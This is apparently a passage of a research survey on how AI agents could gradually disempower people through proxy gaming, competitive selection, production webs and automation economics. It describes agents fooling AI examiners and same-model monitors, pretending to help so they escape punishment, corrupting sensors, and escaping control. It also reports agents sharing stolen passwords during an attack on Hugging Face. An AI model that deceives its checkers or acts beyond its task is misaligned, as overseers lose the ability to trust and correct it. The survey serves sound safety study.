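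People have often noticed a bad proxy in time. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig, who had found a fast way to solve linear programming problems, used a computer to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and chose a sensible diet himself. Critics of Christiano's argument expect the same with AI. They think people will try it on everything, find out where it gives absurd answers, and stop using it there.

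But Dantzig could read the computer's diet plan before he ate anything. An AI agent that acts on its own may carry out its plan before anyone reads it, and its mistakes are likely to be less obvious than 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig also had no competitor who would put him out of business if he ignored the computer. We therefore can't infer much about agents that trade from tools that only give advice.

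Critics also asked why so little of this had happened yet if the argument was right. There is more evidence now than in 2019. Neth cites research in which language models flattered and deceived people because users liked the results, and other research in which models cheated at programming tasks and hid what they had done. This is good evidence that AI systems exploit proxies, but much weaker evidence for Christiano's more controversial claim, since researchers found these failures and can train models to avoid them.

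Another objection is that trouble with goals that are hard to measure is only one of AI's limitations. AI also does better where there is plenty of data, for example, and critics ask why that difference shouldn't shape the future just as much. One answer is that better AI will probably need less data, whereas a more capable agent with a bad reward will be better at pursuing it. That answer is weaker if agents learn to do what people mean even when the reward favors something else.

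Carl Shulman, in a comment on Christiano's essay, doubted that the world could stay for long in the condition it describes. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI systems would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as the manipulation of social media users. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose control almost completely. In the hopeful case, customers in a market would buy agents to protect them from other companies' agents, provided they could tell which agents were loyal.

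### Why people might not turn back

Even if people notice that a proxy has failed, they may not be able to abandon it. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) discusses possible reasons. A company that gives up a profitable AI system may lose business to one that keeps it. Those who profit from the system can lobby against new rules. The public may disagree about whether anything is wrong, particularly when every published figure is improving. If AI does most of the work of doctors and lawyers, people may stop learning to do it themselves. The AI systems may also resist changes that would lower their scores.

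Clarke compares this to the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes had good reasons to sell land to the British for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars with those that had them. But each sale gave the British more influence. In 1848 they bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Trades that made sense for each tribe left the Māori as a whole with less control over their future. The British also broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, so trade alone doesn't explain the outcome, and good laws might have prevented much of it.

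How bad life would be under poor proxies is also unclear. Clarke describes CompStat, a crime-tracking system used by American police departments that affects officers' promotion and pay. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that it was really down about 40 per cent. Officers had reason to leave crimes out of the records, and some victims suffered as a result. A fall of 40 per cent would still be a large improvement, but other successful measures began at the same time, so Clarke thinks CompStat may have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. The pressure on academics to publish is a milder case. It does some harm to research, but much important work still gets done.

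### When doing is cheaper than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give an economic reason why corrections might fall behind. They compare what it costs an AI agent to do a task with what it costs a person to check the result. The first cost falls as computing and knowledge grow. The second depends on the time of human experts, who can't work much faster than they do now. In their model:

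cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the result is clear ÷ expert's experience

A programmer may learn within milliseconds that a program won't run, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. Experienced people can often predict the outcome without waiting, but they charge more. If their wages rise faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive.

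Suppose AI agents can do 70 per cent of all tasks for less than people charge, while people can afford to check the results of 45 per cent. Catalini and colleagues call this difference of 25 percentage points the measurability gap. Companies still have a reason to use agents for the unchecked tasks, because they keep the savings and other people bear part of the losses when something goes wrong. For example, an investment agent could earn steady profits for years by taking a small risk of an enormous loss, and it would score well on every available measure until that loss occurred.

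Catalini and colleagues describe the result as "counterfeit utility", meaning work that looks valuable and isn't. The amount of it is:

counterfeit work = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × total work by agents

If agents do 1,000 units of work, people can check 60 per cent of it, and alignment is 0.9, the economy gets 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units of counterfeit work. If agents do ten times as much work and people can check only 20 per cent of it, counterfeit work rises to 800 units, even though alignment is still 0.9. Official statistics may count much of this as growth, since somebody paid for it.

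Human control could weaken while these figures improve. Junior lawyers and programmers learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it. If agents take over those parts, fewer people will gain the experience needed to check the agents. Experts who correct an agent's mistakes also produce data that helps replace them. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline is consistent with agents taking over junior work, but it doesn't show that the next generation of experts will be worse at checking.

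Catalini and colleagues' model probably overstates how much is lost when work goes unchecked, because it counts only work that people can check as production. In the first example, people can't check 400 units, and the model gives all of them no value even though 360 aren't counterfeit. A bridge built from a correct design stands up even if nobody checked the design. The claim that the gap will widen also rests more on assumptions about costs than on measurements of them. Catalini and colleagues think people could avoid a bad outcome by building tools that make agents' behaviour easier to inspect, training experts in simulations, and designing agents that become more cautious when nobody can supervise them.

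### Can AI measure what people can't?

AI may also make many more things measurable. Catalini and colleagues expect it to keep making it possible to measure things that nobody could before. The school could hire an AI examiner to interview each pupil about a new problem and judge the reasoning, which would take human teachers far too long. If the examiner can measure *b* accurately, the school can reward both activities and the agent will choose 50 hours of each.

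The agent might, however, be able to impress the examiner by coaching pupils to sound thoughtful without teaching them to reason. If an hour of coaching raises the examiner's mark by half as much as an hour of real teaching, the agent has no reason to coach, and the pupils get the best outcome, a welfare of 14.1. If an hour of coaching raises the mark by twice as much, the agent does best by spending about 33 hours on test practice, 67 on coaching and none on unfamiliar problems. The pupils' welfare then falls to 5.8, below the 10 they would have had if the school had rewarded only test practice.

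A new measure therefore helps when doing the job is the easiest way to score well, but it can do more harm than having no measure when faking is easier. Better AI could change how hard either one is. It makes examiners harder to fool, but it also makes the agents they examine better at fooling them.

An examiner is likely to miss more of an agent's errors if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 per cent of the agent's lessons contain a serious error. An examiner that misses one error in ten would leave 1 per cent of all lessons with an undetected error. If the examiner runs on the same AI model as the agent and misses eight in ten, 8 per cent of all lessons would have one. The school would see a positive report in both cases. Catalini and colleagues consider this false confidence one of the main dangers of using AI to check AI.

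Christiano is more optimistic about the crudest kinds of cheating. In reply to Shulman, he wrote that an AI system would usually have to pass through intermediate stages before it could corrupt the sensors people use to watch it, and that a weaker AI could often recognise the signs. He expects this protection to last a long time but eventually fail. Cases are harder when nothing looks wrong and people would need to understand very complicated facts to see the problem.

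People can still test the examiner without checking every lesson. The school could follow 50 pupils for two years, give them problems that neither the agent nor the examiner has seen, and compare the results with the examiner's marks. Such studies would be slow and expensive, and schools might not pay for enough of them because the findings would be a public good.

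## Does competition push out firms and agents that spend resources on people?

Teaching pupils to reason costs a tutoring company more than drilling them for a test. A rival that drills them can charge less or open more classes, and if parents can see only test scores, it may be the only company left after some years. This is an example of selection, which nobody has to plan. Firms or agents with some traits survive more often and leave more copies than others, so those traits spread. If helping people uses resources and brings in no money, selection may favour agents that don't help, even if nearly all agents started out helpful.

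### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch turns this worry into a story about the whole economy. Competing technology companies sell "management assistant" software that analyzes a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so almost every industry adopts the software.

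The most automated firms make deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Some supply materials, buildings and power, and others run robot factories that can make almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. One firm in the web develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

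For a while people live well, because the web sells them a great many goods at very low prices. But its companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts can't easily find harm, since the test in competition law is whether consumers are better off, and consumers are getting bargains. Even the companies' own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

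Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up with the web, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules too. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps.

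Critch gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that friend alone. Similarly, if one company refuses to automate, its customers can go to a competitor, so making a single company or AI system more considerate may change very little. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself, as well as build agents that strongly prefer not to displace people.

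In 2016, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had already described an "ascended economy", a self-contained network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. Critch adds the claim that it hardly matters who takes which step. The three versions illustrate this claim but are weak evidence for it, since Critch chose all three endings.

### What a loyal company would do with its profits

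Paul Christiano's own account of failing proxies also ends with people losing control, but he thought the story left out the most important step. In an exchange with Critch, he argued that a company whose AI is loyal to its shareholders can do everything the companies in the web do, including automating completely, trading at full speed and reinvesting as much as its rivals. The shareholders still own the company, so it can give them the proceeds when they want food or clean water. If oxygen were running out, loyal AI systems would work as hard to secure it as they had worked to build factories.

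On this view, we can predict from competition that companies will produce and save a great deal, but not who will eventually benefit. The shareholders in Critch's story get nothing in the end, so their AI systems must have failed them. Christiano concluded that the story is dangerous only to the extent that agents are disloyal, and that the best remedy is to make them loyal.

Christiano also thought that looking after people would only slightly weaken a company's ability to compete. Suppose the average owner saves 99 per cent of income and one owner saves 95 per cent. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about a third, and the owner is nearly 7,000 times richer than at the start.

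Critch answered that loyalty comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to stop holding them. It warns them that its decisions will suit them less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would be at a disadvantage. The boards fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may even hinder one. Small losses of this kind can add up. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99 per cent of what the directors cared about, practically nothing would be left.

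Critch also doubted that owners who care about people could grow rich first and be generous later. The easiest way to grow may be to invest in companies that pursue only growth, or to copy them, and either makes such companies more common. Christiano asked why those companies would grow faster, and he didn't accept the example of the chief executive. A system that keeps its owners content day to day while drifting further from what they really want is a standard example of what alignment researchers try to prevent.

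Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano. He argued that loyal AI advisers would warn governments that the race was going to kill everyone, including their leaders, and that a handful of powerful governments could stop it. Governments have regulated companies for much smaller reasons, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident, and put the chance at 10 per cent or more that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out.

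The dispute depends largely on how much keeping an agent loyal puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano's figures cover the cost of providing for people, which could be tiny in a very rich economy. Critch's example is about the delay while people check decisions, which becomes a greater disadvantage as machines get faster. If an agent can stay loyal without being checked, Christiano is right that loyal agents face little competitive disadvantage. If it can't, Critch's view gets some support from the model of Catalini and colleagues, in which checking depends on scarce human experts. Even if agents stay loyal without checks, a company that is loyal to its shareholders may do nothing for people who own no shares.

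### Seven generations

To illustrate the selection argument, suppose agents use their output to make copies of themselves. Selfish agents use all of it, while sharing agents give half to people and so make half as many copies. At the start, one agent in 100 is selfish.

With each generation, the number of selfish agents doubles relative to the number of sharing ones, even though no agent changes its mind or breaks a promise. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 128 to 99 after seven generations, when selfish agents first become a majority, at 56 per cent. After ten generations they make up 91 per cent, and people's share of all output has fallen from 49.5 per cent to about 4 per cent.

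Selfish agents take over much more slowly when sharing agents give away less. If sharing agents give away 10 per cent of their output, the selfish agents need 44 generations to become a majority. If they give away 1 per cent, it takes 458 generations. If a generation lasted three months, that would be 11 years and about 114 years. This supports Christiano's point that it matters how much agents give up, although selfish agents eventually win out even when the amount is small, if nothing counters their advantage.

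However, the calculation leaves out several things that could offset selfish agents' advantage. Customers might reward agents for helping, other agents might refuse to deal with selfish ones, and people might stop copying selfish ones. A generous agent could also grow as fast as a selfish one by investing everything now and giving later. Economists have built some of these possibilities into more detailed models.

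### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) asks whether market prices can restrain selfish machines. In its model, each firm owns one machine. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, but the machine's software determines how its output is divided between new machines and goods for people. Every new machine runs a copy of that software. People are best off when each machine makes exactly one replacement for itself and the rest of its output is consumer goods.

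Suppose a machine makes one replacement for itself and two units of consumer goods a year. A copying error then produces a machine that makes 1.1 new machines and 1.9 units of consumer goods. If a new machine sells for the same price as a unit of consumer goods, the owner earns as much as before and has no reason to unplug it. But the faulty type becomes 10 per cent more common, relative to the others, in every generation.

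As supporters of markets expect, prices could stop this if buyers understood the software perfectly. Nobody would pay for the faulty type of machine, so owners would earn less from running these machines and give them less electricity. The machines would then make fewer copies of themselves, and the type would die out.

The result holds only if buyers know exactly how many machines a seller's machine has made. Ely and Szentes also model buyers who see a noisy signal of that number, and let prices depend on the signal. However accurate the signal is, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

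This happens because small errors are hard to detect. As an error gets smaller, the faulty machine's advantage in making copies shrinks, but the market's penalty shrinks much faster. Suppose the penalty is 20 times the square of the advantage. A machine that makes 0.1 too many copies suffers a penalty of 0.2 and dies out, but one that makes 0.01 too many suffers a penalty of only 0.002 and spreads. Better signals might raise the 20 to 2,000, but an error of 0.0001 would still spread. Once the slightly faulty machines have taken over, another small error can build on the first.

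The model's result does not depend on machines scheming or fighting, and people keep control of the electricity. It is a serious objection to the idea that profit-seeking owners will automatically eliminate agents that waste resources on their own growth. But the model describes only where the economy ends up, not how long it takes to get there. A type with an advantage of 0.0001 would need about 46,000 generations to grow from 1 per cent of all machines to a majority. People in the model also can't rewrite the software. In the final state, electricity sells for nothing, so the owners of the electricity would lose nothing by switching the machines off.

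### A farming game among AI agents

If buyers can't restrain selfish agents, other agents might. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests this in a simulated economy where AI agents run farms. People do no work and have no control after the start. They only drink the beer that the agents choose to send them.

There are 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. An AI model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, makes each farm's decisions by following the farm's constitution, a short list of written principles that is also its only memory. Each round has three stages:

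1. **Planting.** The agent chooses between two colours of seed. Five colours yield between 1 and 5 units, in an order that differs between farms, and rotten seeds yield nothing.
2. **Trading.** Chance pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each agent learns what its partner's constitution commits it to and then accepts or refuses. They can make beer only if both accept.
3. **Sharing.** Each agent decides what percentage of its beer to send to people. It invests the rest in expansion.

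Then 40 farms close and new ones take their places. The more beer a farm has invested, the more likely it is to win a new farm, which inherits the older farm's constitution. Finally, the agents revise their constitutions. In each round, there is a 25 per cent chance that the model will rewrite one of a farm's principles from scratch, based only on what happened to the farm in that round. The model then revises the whole list to include anything the farm has learned, such as which seeds grow best.

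Chassang started all 100 farms with the same constitution and ran the 100-round game ten times for each constitution. Simple altruists had a rule to send at least half their beer to people. Enforcers also refused to trade with anyone who had not committed to sending at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers went further and refused partners who were not choosy about their own partners. Pragmatic enforcers relaxed these rules when sharing became uncommon.

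| Constitution at the start | Beer produced | Beer sent to people | Share sent to people | Trades that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruists | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Enforcers | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Norm enforcers | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcers | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

The simple altruists produced the most beer but sent people the least. Because they traded with everybody, a farm that stopped sharing could still find partners and had more beer to invest, so sharing quickly collapsed.

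Enforcers kept sharing going for longer, but their rule against partnering with selfish farms has a weakness. While nearly everyone shares, a farm loses nothing by dropping the rule, and as more farms drop it, selfish farms can find partners again. A second rule against trading with farms that have dropped the first has the same problem, because somebody has to enforce it too.

Norm enforcers avoid this by requiring their partners to be as strict as they are. Chassang proves that in a very large population, a small group that departs from the norm in any way will die out, since almost nobody will trade with it. But in the simulation, norm enforcers also refused many useful trades. They sent people a larger share of the beer than ordinary enforcers did, but the total amount was hardly larger.

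Norm enforcers also do badly once selfish farms are common. Suppose norm enforcers give away half their beer and the two groups never trade with each other. If 30 per cent of farms are selfish, a selfish farm finds a partner 30 per cent of the time and invests everything. A norm enforcer finds one 70 per cent of the time and invests half, which comes to 35 per cent, so norm enforcers grow faster. If 40 per cent are selfish, the figures are 40 per cent for selfish farms and 30 per cent for norm enforcers, so selfish farms grow faster. Norm enforcers therefore need to make up at least two thirds of the population to keep their share from shrinking.

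In a small population, chance will eventually push the share of selfish farms above one third. Chassang calculates that, if changes of type were rare and equally likely in both directions, the norm enforcers in a population of ten farms would be in charge about 1/513 of the time over the very long run.

Pragmatic enforcers survive bad periods by suspending their principles. In Chassang's theory, they share nothing and trade with anyone when they are few, then go back to sharing and refusing partners once they have a large enough majority. Under suitable conditions, this puts them in charge at least half the time. In the simulation, Chassang used a milder version, in which pragmatic farms sent 50 per cent of their beer to people if their partner had promised to share and 30 per cent if not. They applied their full trading rules only when all farms together had sent more than 40 per cent of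 their beer to people in the previous round. They delivered about a quarter more beer to people than the norm enforcers did.

This resembles the patient owner in Christiano's argument, who invests now and gives later. The drawback is that people may need something to live on in the meantime.

None of the constitutions lasted. In the last 20 rounds, farms that had started as altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers sent people only about 6 per cent of their beer. The pragmatic enforcers also came to share less, though still more than the other groups. Few farms became openly selfish. More often, the promise to people became weaker or conditional, or was replaced by notes about seeds and growth.

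Part of this decline may come from rules being overwritten by chance rather than from selection. A constitution has room for ten principles, and if each place is equally likely to be rewritten, the sharing rule has a 2.5 per cent chance of being overwritten in every round. Even if generous farms grew as fast as selfish ones, only about 8 per cent of family lines would keep the original rule for 100 rounds. But chance overwriting alone can't easily explain the large differences between the four groups, so the trading rules do seem to matter. Chassang found the same order of results with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. A single run with GPT-5-mini also favoured the pragmatic enforcers, though in one variant the norm enforcers did worse than ordinary enforcers.

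All of this depends on agents being able to read each other's constitutions. Chassang notes that Anthropic has published a good deal about the constitution of its model Claude, but that outsiders may find it hard to check whether a model applies its constitution to every important decision. Checking might also require companies to reveal trade secrets. A selfish farm that could display a generous constitution would keep its beer without losing its partners. Ely and Szentes's results are a reason to worry about even small gaps in what agents can see of each other, though nobody has shown that the farming game is equally sensitive to them.

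This kind of discipline also requires that the agents need each other. A company that grew its own barley and hops could ignore everyone else's trading rules. If AI makes it cheap to direct a large organisation, as Coase's theory allows, companies could make more for themselves and stop trading, and the discipline could disappear.

### When helping people is good insurance

People in the farming game have nothing to offer the agents. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers what happens if AI systems still need people. Copies of one AI model share the same software and often the same data centres, so a single failure can stop all of them at once, and someone then has to restore them. If people restore only the copies that have helped them, helping people protects a copy from being lost in such a failure.

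Selection can favour AI systems that help people only if the reward goes to the systems that helped. Suppose one family of AI systems spends resources on public health, and a healthier population then repairs every AI system equally well. Rival families receive the same repairs without spending anything, so they grow faster. Lo and Zhao find that selection never favours helping in this case, however much people benefit.

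In the simplest version of their model, the fraction of the time that AI systems end up helping people is:

p ÷ c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) ÷ (2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, and c is the fraction of its resources that an AI system gives up to help. People restore a helpful system with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they choose. The variable h is the AI systems' ability to restore themselves relative to people's ability to restore them. AI systems never help if the result is below zero and always help if it is above one.

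Suppose failures happen in 2 per cent of generations and helping uses 10 per cent of resources. If people choose perfectly and AI systems can't restore themselves at all, the systems help 20 per cent of the time. This falls to 8 per cent if people choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, and to zero at about 85 per cent accuracy. Self-repair also reduces help. If people choose perfectly but the systems have a capacity for self-repair one tenth as large as people's, they help 10 per cent of the time, and at about one fifth they stop helping.

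The pressure on an AI system to help people therefore disappears once it can recover fairly well without them, even if it isn't fully independent of them. A growing AI population can have the same effect without any better technology, because each system gets a smaller share of the repairs that people can provide. AI systems might also invest in repairing themselves. Once self-repair insures them using fewer resources than helping people does, selection favours switching to it completely.

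Regular payment works better than repairs after rare failures. Suppose people also reward AI systems in normal times with 12.5 per cent of what each earns, and choose correctly 90 per cent of the time. Helpful systems then receive 11.25 per cent on average and unhelpful ones 1.25 per cent. The difference of 10 percentage points covers the whole cost of helping, so selection favours systems that always help. Miller and Drexler had this case in mind, with human customers paying for service. It lasts only as long as people can tell which systems served them and have enough income to pay.

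People may also stop choosing carefully, since careful choice is a public good. Lo and Zhao treat it as a habit that people inherit, and find that it dies out if its benefits are entirely shared. That is probably too pessimistic, since people can pay inspectors through taxes instead of waiting for a habit to spread. But inspectors would have the same trouble telling real help from a good imitation.

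Punishing unhelpful AI systems makes pretending to help more advantageous. In one example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent, and inspectors are wrong one time in ten. Selection favours real help only if the penalty for being unhelpful is between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's growth. Unhelpful systems grow fastest if the penalty is smaller, while a larger one takes so much growth from honest systems through mistaken punishments that pretenders do better.

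People may die out even if AI systems give them some help, because the model assumes that unhelpful AI harms people more as it becomes more common. When AI systems can recover and grow alone, the outcome may depend on the chance timing of failures. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, varying only when failures happened. In 52 per cent of them, AI systems became helpful enough within ten human generations for people to keep growing in number. Early failures helped people by holding back the AI population while the human population grew. If AI systems can't restore themselves, they can't drive people to extinction in this model, because fewer people means fewer repairs.

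Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has good estimates of the numbers that go into them. The direction of the effects is more believable than their size. Becoming better able to manage without people seems unlikely to give an AI system more reason to help them, unless it already cares about them.

### Natural selection or breeding?

All these models assume that AI systems undergo something like natural selection. Dan Hendrycks made the general case for this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals. AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three, and Hendrycks expected them to become selfish, as animals usually do.

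The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs also meet the three conditions. Breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing, and many breeds became obedient and gentle. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are in a similar position, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, did not come about because GPT-4 copied itself and outcompeted its rivals. Even ruthless competition between companies could therefore favour docile AI systems, if buyers want docility. They add that a domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

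Natural selection is also a poor model of how AI systems change. Companies borrow ideas from each other, so good features don't pass only from parent to offspring, and engineers can redesign a system in one large step. Digital copying is also very accurate, so the small random errors in Ely and Szentes's model might be rare, although deliberate updates could have small unintended effects of the same kind.

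The comparison with breeding is weaker when traits are hidden. As Darwin wrote in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, "Man can act only on external and visible characters". People in Ely and Szentes's model are breeders, since they choose which machines to buy and power, but they fail because they can't see exactly what they are choosing. In reply to worries about hidden traits, Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers ever responding, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that. Ely and Szentes explain why buyers might miss the fault in any one machine, but not why a whole society would watch its consumer goods disappear and never go back to an older version of the software.

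A breeder also has to select for the right traits. An owner who runs ten trading agents and copies the most profitable one is selecting for profit, and will get kindness to customers, honesty with suppliers or care for bystanders only where these are profitable. Researchers can test this directly, for example by keeping only the prompts of agents that succeed in a market. Boudry and Friederich's argument is therefore reassuring about agents that want power for its own sake, since few customers would knowingly buy them, but much less so about harms that owners don't notice or don't have to pay for.

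Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that natural selection could make very capable AI systems a grave danger if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats this warning but argues that such an escape isn't imminent.

The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 gives some idea of how traits could spread among agents before that point. The agents shared methods and stolen passwords on a message board they had set up, though the reports Chassang cites don't suggest that they made full copies of themselves. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because it saw "peers doing it". Another judged the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and refused to join. Agents that arrived later adopted an earlier agent's mistaken beliefs about how their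 work would be graded.

Boudry and Friederich would count this spread of ideas between agents as a reason to doubt that natural selection explains much about AI. Chassang treats the ideas themselves as what selection acts on. Either way, an owner who chose a well-behaved agent could find that it had picked up new habits from the agents it worked with. The attack happened during a test of the models' abilities, so it doesn't show whether paying customers would have noticed in time.

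## What happens when people earn and spend a shrinking share of the money?

Customers can reward the agents that serve them only while they have money to spend, and most people get their money by working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen to the economy, culture and states if AI took over that work. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence that requires no revolt by AI systems and no sudden leap in their abilities.

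Their argument starts from the claim that the economy now serves people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that it always will. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. About 60 per cent of output pays for labour, a share that has stayed roughly stable for over a century. People are therefore on both sides of most trades. A customer can count on finding coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work.

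The two figures cover only consumer spending and income from work, but machines don't receive or spend the rest. The other 30 per cent of spending is mostly investment and government purchases, and much of the other 40 per cent of income goes to people who own land, buildings and companies.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why the economy serves people. The first is that people steer it on purpose when they boycott a company, go on strike, refuse to work in an industry or pay extra for goods that match their values. The second is that the economy depends on people. An employer has to offer terms that workers will accept, and a country that let its workers starve would soon have nothing to sell. This dependence protects people even when nobody is thinking about their welfare. It is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

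AI could weaken both protections. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and an industry that people refuse to work in can run on AI instead. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do, and AI may come to do both. Companies would have strong reasons to switch, because they can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing and don't owe it a minimum wage. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave companies with fewer people to hire.

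How far labour's share of income would fall depends on whether AI still needs people, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). If AI remains a tool that people have to direct, human thinking stays scarce while AI becomes plentiful, and labour keeps a substantial share. If AI can do every essential task alone, hardware such as processors and robots becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Wages may fall with little warning. In a simple simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, they grow at first and then collapse before AI can do everything.

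As people's share of spending falls, prices give their wants less weight, and the economy turns towards whatever the remaining buyers want.

### More money and less land

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy around them looks wealthy.

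Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's share of spending falls from 70 per cent to 10 per cent. Their spending rises from 70 to 100, so they can buy more of anything that factories can make in greater numbers. But the supply of land stays fixed at 100 plots. If every buyer spends a tenth of their money on land, the price of a plot rises from 0.1 to 1, and the number of plots people can buy falls from 70 to 10.

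People could not keep all 70 plots even by giving up everything else, because the other buyers now spend 90 on land. Keeping the 70 plots would take 210, more than twice what people have. If they spent all their money on land, they would get only 53 plots.

Whether people are worse off in absolute terms depends on how much land they need. If they can feed themselves from 20 plots, they can get those for 22.5 and still have more left for everything else than they had at the start. If they need 60 plots, they can't afford them even if they spend all their money on land. If output grew further, to 10,000, and people still had 100 to spend, all of it would buy only 9 plots.

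Energy and raw materials could become expensive in the same way. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because other customers pay better. But goods that mostly take thinking to produce could become very cheap, so a family might have all the entertainment it wants and still be unable to afford a house.

The example assumes that everyone has to bid for land. A family that already owns its plot can stay there, or sell it for ten times the old price, so tenants would suffer first. A town can also reserve land for housing, no matter how much a data centre would pay. The example also leaves out who has the other 900. If that money belongs to companies with human shareholders who can spend it as they like, people haven't really lost it.

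### Why companies may not protect their own customers

Companies need customers, so one might expect them to stop replacing workers before the workers can no longer afford their products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why they may not. In their model, an industry's workers are also its customers. A company that automates a task keeps the whole saving, s. The worker it lays off then spends less, which costs the industry ℓ in sales, but competition spreads that loss over all N companies. Each company automates this share of its tasks:

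(s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

k is the rate at which the cost of adapting tasks to AI rises as a company automates more of them. If the companies decided together, they would take the whole loss into account and automate only (s − ℓ) ÷ k.

Suppose a task costs 1 in wages or 0.30 with AI, so automating it saves 0.70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining 0.70 in the industry, so sales fall by 0.35. If there are seven companies, the one that automates loses only 0.05 of this. With k equal to 1, the results are:

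| | Companies decide together | Each company decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 35% | 65% |
| Workers' income (100 = no automation) | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Profit gained, as a share of the original wage bill | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Workers and owners both do worse when each company decides alone how much to automate. Every company can see this, but each still earns more by automating 65 per cent of its tasks whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement wouldn't hold. A monopolist would stop at 35 per cent because it would bear the whole loss of sales from automating. Competition therefore makes customers poorer in this case, although it usually helps them.

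Neither a basic income nor a tax on profits changes a company's decision to automate. A basic income raises the company's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates, and a tax on profits takes the same fraction either way. A tax of 0.30 on each automated task would reduce automation to 35 per cent of tasks, because it would charge each company for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. Spending by owners reduces automation only a little, and companies would still automate 61 per cent of tasks if owners spent half their profits in the industry.

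Banerjee and Wang (2026) reach a different result with a similar loss of demand in *The Reverse Big Push*. They model a region where law offices, design studios and accountants already use AI. A firm can keep a team of specialists to work with the AI, which improves the service but commits the firm to a fixed payroll. Or it can let the AI do most of the work and pay for each use. The AI supplier is outside the region, so the fees leave the local economy.

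Suppose customers from outside the region spend 60 at each firm. A team costs 40 in wages, and workers spend half their wages locally, so each firm sells 80 if all firms keep their teams and 60 if none do. A firm with a team pays 10 per cent of its sales to the AI supplier, and a firm without one pays 70 per cent. One firm's profit then depends on what the others do:

| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
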